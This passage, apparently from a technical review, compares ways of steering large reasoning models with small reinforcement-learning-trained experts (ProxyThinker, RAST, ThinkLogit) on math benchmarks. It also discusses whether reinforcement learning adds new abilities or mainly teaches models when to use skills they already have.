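Other experts gave less reliable results. OpenVLThinker, another 7B model, scored only 25.3 on MathVision but raised the 32B model's score from 38.4 to 40.8, slightly above the directly trained model. The same expert lowered the 72B model's score from 38.1 to 36.2, so a pair that works at one model size may not work at a larger one.

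*ProxyThinker* also shows that steering can be fast. Xiao and colleagues ran the three models in parallel, much as Liu and colleagues had proposed for proxy-tuning. On eight A100s, a MathVision test took 501 seconds, compared with 451 for the directly trained 32B model. The standard implementation, which runs the models in sequence, took 19,133 seconds.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

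Ouyang et al. and Xiao et al. both explain their results by saying that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. If so, the small model learns when to check a step or try another approach, and the large model can use its better skills to do the checking.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this idea. In an idealised model, training removes the strategies that fail and leaves the relative preferences among the others unchanged. Suppose an untuned small model guesses 70% of the time, uses a formula 20% of the time and lists all the cases 10% of the time. If guessing fails, training raises the formula to 67% and listing to 33%, which keeps their ratio at two to one. Training has therefore multiplied both probabilities by the same factor. Applying the same change to a large model that starts with 40% guesses and 30% for each of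 the others gives an even split between the formula and listing, as training the large model itself would.

This works only if the same strategies succeed at both sizes. If the small model loses count when it lists cases, it learns in training to avoid listing them. The shift then makes the large model less likely to list cases, even if it would have counted correctly. The theory concerns transfer between problems rather than between model sizes, but this mismatch could be one reason steering falls further behind direct training as the size difference grows.

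Xiao and colleagues compared VL-Rethinker 7B with its untuned version on MathVision, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained model did better with up to four attempts but worse with more. This suggests that the untuned model could already solve many of the problems, only less reliably, although more attempts also mean more lucky guesses. With two or more attempts, the steered 32B model scored between the untuned and the directly trained one. In RAST, the 32B model steered by the 14B pair did worse than the directly trained one on five of the six tests with a single attempt, but Ouyang and colleagues report that it matched or beat the directly trained model on all six when given several attempts.

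Venhoff and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by steering the internal states of untuned models. They sorted the sentences in trained models' solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a vector that makes the untuned model write such a sentence when added to its internal state. The trained model determined which vector to add and when, but the untuned model wrote the text. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap between the untuned and trained versions while changing only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, it closed 11%. With random vectors instead, the untuned models did worse than without steering.

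They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may just capture distillation's changes poorly. Their method also needs the trained version of the same model, so it doesn't show that what a small model learns about when to use its skills carries over to a large one.

A test in *ProxyThinker* supports the same conclusion. Xiao and colleagues trained two 2B models on the same spatial tasks, one by ordinary fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model scored higher on its own, at 61.0% against 58.4%. They then used each model as an expert to steer an untuned 7B model, which scored 62.7% by itself. It scored 62.5% with the fine-tuned expert and 66.3% with the one trained by reinforcement learning.

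ThinkLogit's results fit this pattern less well. Its distilled 7B expert closed 68% of the gap on AIME 2024 and 64% on AMC, while RAST's 7B expert, trained by reinforcement learning, closed 54% and 35%. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but distilled reasoning clearly can carry over. This is probably because a pair of small models, unlike Venhoff and colleagues' vectors, can add skills of its own. When the expert can solve a problem, its shift can lead the large model to the answer whether or not the large model already had the ability. Gains from steering are so only weak evidence that the ability was already there, especially when the expert alone scores nearly as well as the steered model.
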